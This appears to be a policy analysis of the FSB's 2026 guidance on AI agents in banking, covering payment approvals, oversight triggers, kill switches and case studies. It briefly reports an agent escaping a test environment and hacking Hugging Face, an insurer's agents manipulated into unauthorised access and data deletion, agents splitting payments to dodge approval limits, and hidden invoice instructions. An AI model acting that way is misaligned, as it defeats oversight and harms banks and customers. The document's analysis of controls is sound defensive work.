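The participants in Yan's experiment, who had clear descriptions of what an assistant wanted to do, let through about 40% of the excessive actions. Two such approvers deciding independently would both miss about 16%. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86.4% of dangerous commands, and two of them would both miss about 75%. A second careless approver therefore adds little protection. A second approver who simply approves whatever the first one approved adds none, so the employees in step 4 should not see each other's decisions.

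### Detecting approvals that mean nothing

Step 7 is the check for rubber-stamping. The FSB suggested that firms investigate when people consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. It also suggested investigating frequent overrides, which may mean that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. The bank runs this check itself, though a supervisor could ask to see the results.

Suppose an employee has approved 400 payments in a row. If 1% of the payments the agent prepares are bad, there is only a 2% chance that all 400 were good, so the employee has almost certainly missed something. If only 0.1% are bad, that chance rises to 67%. So when the agent is good, a bank can't easily tell a careful approver from a careless one by counting approvals. It would learn more by planting a few false payments, as Utah could do with wrong recommendations, provided that software blocks them from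 being sent.

The FSB also considered incentives, which discussions of human oversight often neglect. It wanted overseers to have the "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", and suggested performance measures that reward the quality of their decisions. An employee whose bonus depends on clearing 300 payments a day has a good reason to approve the 300th without phoning the customer. The bank could instead reward employees for catching false payments, but it would also have to count the legitimate payments they delay. Otherwise, they might refuse every payment that looks slightly odd.

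The draft is less convincing on records. The FSB wanted firms to log the tools and data an agent uses, along with its reasoning at each decision. Google's training run with shortcuts showed that such reasoning can be incomplete, so the payment system's response is better evidence of where the $48,000 went.

### What changed between June and October

The FSB published its final text on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the text still has 12 voluntary practices, with additions on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters story, the FSB now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and no longer advises them to treat agents as "synthetic employees".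 Neither article mentions any change to the draft's controls on payments.

The FSB said it strengthened its advice on agents because of the comments it had received, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. Reuters also cites incidents that had worried policymakers, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

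The triggers are less of a departure than they may sound. The June draft already suggested approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside an agent's original task. But a trigger based on risk can catch payments that a limit based on value misses. The bakery's bank might compare the two like this:

| Payment the agent prepares | Approvals needed under value limits | Approvals needed under risk-based triggers |
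|---|---|---|
| $48,000 for an oven, to a new payee | Two | Two |
| $30,000 for monthly wages, to the same staff as last month | Two | One |
| $900 to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday | None | One |
| Fifty payments of $960 to one payee in a day | None | One from the second payment, two from the 27th |

The last row assumes that the bank applies its $1,000 and $25,000 limits to the day's total payments to each payee. Otherwise, an agent could send $48,000 in small payments that nobody approves. It could do this without intending to evade the limits. If a large payment is on hold, the agent may look for another way to finish the job, and splitting the payment is an obvious option.

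A trigger has to be clear enough for software to test. Software can test whether "the bank details changed in the past 30 days", but not whether "the payment looks unusual" unless the bank defines "unusual". The software has to do the testing because the agent may ignore a trigger that exists only in its prompt.

Triggers also take up staff time. A bank that adds a trigger after every incident could soon have so many reviews that its approvers stop reading them.

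### Why an agent is not a synthetic employee

The June draft suggested that firms should adapt their human resources controls to agents as these became more common. The FSB replaced this suggestion with advice to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, The Express Tribune reports.

Part of the comparison was useful. A well-run bank gives each new employee an account and a manager, limits what they can approve, and closes the account when they leave. Agents need all of this too, and a bank that already does it for 10,000 people could extend it to agents fairly easily.

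But personnel controls also rely on things that agents lack. An employee with permission to send $25,000 will usually hesitate before paying it into a stranger's account, partly from common sense and partly from fear of losing their job. That hesitation gives the bank some protection beyond its written rules. An agent may follow the same rules and still meet its goal in a way no employee would have considered. A trusted employee also changes little from week to week, whereas a supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight. The FSB warned in June that suppliers may do so without adequate notice.

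Treating agents as employees could be particularly harmful for dual authorisation, because a bank might then let one agent prepare a payment and two others approve it. The calculation with q² assumes independent mistakes, but three copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistake. If the first accepts a false invoice, the other two probably will too. Using different models would help somewhat, though they may have learned from similar data. At least one approver should be a person who can check the request by some other means, such as a phone call.

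The FSB did accept that software may have to do much of the monitoring, because people cannot watch large numbers of agents in real time. This is consistent with dropping the comparison. A program that raises an alarm when an agent opens customer records unrelated to its task can be useful even if it misses some cases, because it cannot approve anything.

### Technology-neutral rules or duties for agents

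Bank associations in the United States, Germany and Spain responded to the consultation, as did insurers' groups and AI companies (FSB, *Summary of document history*, 2026). The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large financial firms, asked for principles-based, technology-neutral practices and opposed prescriptive ones. A technology-neutral rule applies to a task however a firm carries it out.

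Some good arguments support its position. A detailed rule about today's agents may make little sense in two years. Firms would also argue about definitions, and a bank could call its agent "workflow automation" to avoid the rule. A trade body has an obvious interest in flexible rules, but that does not make these arguments wrong. *Response to Consultation*, from the Institute of International Finance (IIF), another industry body, adds that IIF members welcomed the FSB's recognition that not adopting AI can itself create risks. For example, a bank that relies on slow manual checks may miss frauds that software would catch.

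Others wanted the FSB to go into more detail. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* praised the draft's section on agents' risks and proposed six additions to the list. EthicAI sells independent assessments of AI, so it too has an interest in the result. The main argument for specific duties is that a bank can satisfy a broad principle too easily. If a rule requires only "effective" oversight, a bank may claim to comply by assigning an employee who has three seconds to review each payment.

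The argument mixes up whether a rule names a technology with whether it is precise. "Two people must approve any payment above $25,000" is precise, but it applies equally to a clerk, a fixed program and an AI agent. The market access rule works in much the same way. A supervisor could therefore write the technology-neutral rules the industry wants and still make them strict. Firms that want to avoid fixed limits will not accept this, but those that object only to rules that name AI agents should be able to.

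Some duties do have to mention agents, or at least software that chooses its own steps. One is testing whether an agent will obey an instruction hidden in an invoice, which is unnecessary for a fixed program. The FSB also suggested testing how agents behave with other agents, both before and after deployment, which would be pointless for most older software. These duties concern how a bank finds faults, so they will probably need revising as the technology changes, while a limit on payments should last longer.

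The American revision is not technology-neutral either. It explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, so two systems that estimate the same borrower's chance of default could face different guidance because one uses a language model. A neutral approach would have covered both estimates and dealt separately with any system that can pay out the loan.

### How banks apply the practices

The FSB's decisions create no legal duties, and it says that the practices are not an international standard. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden nevertheless expects them to influence supervisors and recommends that firms compare their own governance with them. A supervisor might, for instance, ask a bank why its agent can send payments without approval when the FSB advises otherwise. In Britain, that question would fit the FCA's position that firms remain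 responsible for their agents. An American supervisor would have to rely on general powers, at least until guidance covers agents.

The evidence on what banks do comes mostly from case studies of unnamed firms. Some large banks keep a central inventory of their AI systems. For each agent, they also record an identifier, its guardrails and the tools it can use. A few "certify" agents for use within set boundaries and let several departments reuse them. Other banks, which use less AI, keep their inventory in a spreadsheet. That may be enough for five agents, but a spreadsheet cannot block an agent from using a tool it isn't approved to use.

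The most informative case is a large international bank whose agent looks for new kinds of fraud. The bank's systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day, such as card payments and activity in its app. When the agent finds a suspicious pattern, it proposes a detection rule, which the bank's fraud analysts must approve before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The FSB reports that the agent helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with a year earlier.

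This arrangement avoids much of the problem with approving individual actions. The bank handles millions of payments, far too many for people to review, but its analysts can examine a few new rules properly. They can also test a rule on past payments, much as validators test a model. Suppose last month's 10 million payments included 1,000 frauds, and a proposed rule would have flagged 5,000 payments, 400 of them fraudulent. The rule would have caught 40% of the frauds and held up 4,600 legitimate payments. The analysts can decide whether that is worthwhile before the rule affects any customers, and they can switch it off later if they were wrong.

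The case provides less evidence of how well the analysts do their job. The FSB does not report how many of the agent's proposals the analysts rejected, or how many honest customers the new rules inconvenienced. It is also unclear how much of the 20% came from the agent, since fraud losses change for other reasons too. A rule that flags payments is safer than an agent that makes them, because the bank can release a blocked payment an hour later but may never recover one sent to a thief.

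In a test, a large life insurer found that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems the agents were not authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT. The insurer learned this before any harm occurred, which is a good argument for such tests. The result also suggests that a firm should not treat an agent's good behaviour in ordinary work as evidence of how it will behave when somebody tries to mislead it.

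### Failures across several banks

All these controls operate inside one firm. AI Standards Lab, which also responded to the consultation, argued that each bank can adopt AI sensibly and still add to a risk that no single bank's controls detect. If several banks assess borrowers with the same algorithm, they will all reject the same people. Buying from different suppliers may not solve this, since different systems can fail in the same way.

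Something similar could happen with payments. Suppose criminals discover wording that makes a widely used model treat a false invoice as routine, and 40 banks use agents based on that model. If the criminals take 50 payments of $900 from each bank, each loses $45,000, which it might mistake for ordinary fraud. Together the banks lose $1.8 million. The FSB encouraged firms to share information about incidents and near-misses, so the first bank to notice could warn the rest. The Lab suggested that the FSB also consider whether supervisors should watch for such patterns themselves, since they can compare banks in a way that the banks cannot.

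The Lab also questioned the assumption that employees can take over when an AI system fails, because people lose skills they no longer use. The bank may also have too few employees. If an agent prepares 6,000 payments a day and an employee can prepare 200, the bank needs 30 people to replace it. If the bank has kept only five, they can prepare 1,000 a day, and after three days without the agent, 15,000 customers' payments will be waiting. A manager who knows this may hesitate to shut the agent off, even with good reason to suspect a fault.

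A partial shut-off would make that decision easier. The FSB's idea of a kill switch includes moving work from the agent to people in stages. If a tenth of the payments go to new payees, the bank could stop the agent from preparing those and let it continue with the rest. Its five employees would then have 600 payments a day to prepare, which they could handle while engineers looked for the fault.
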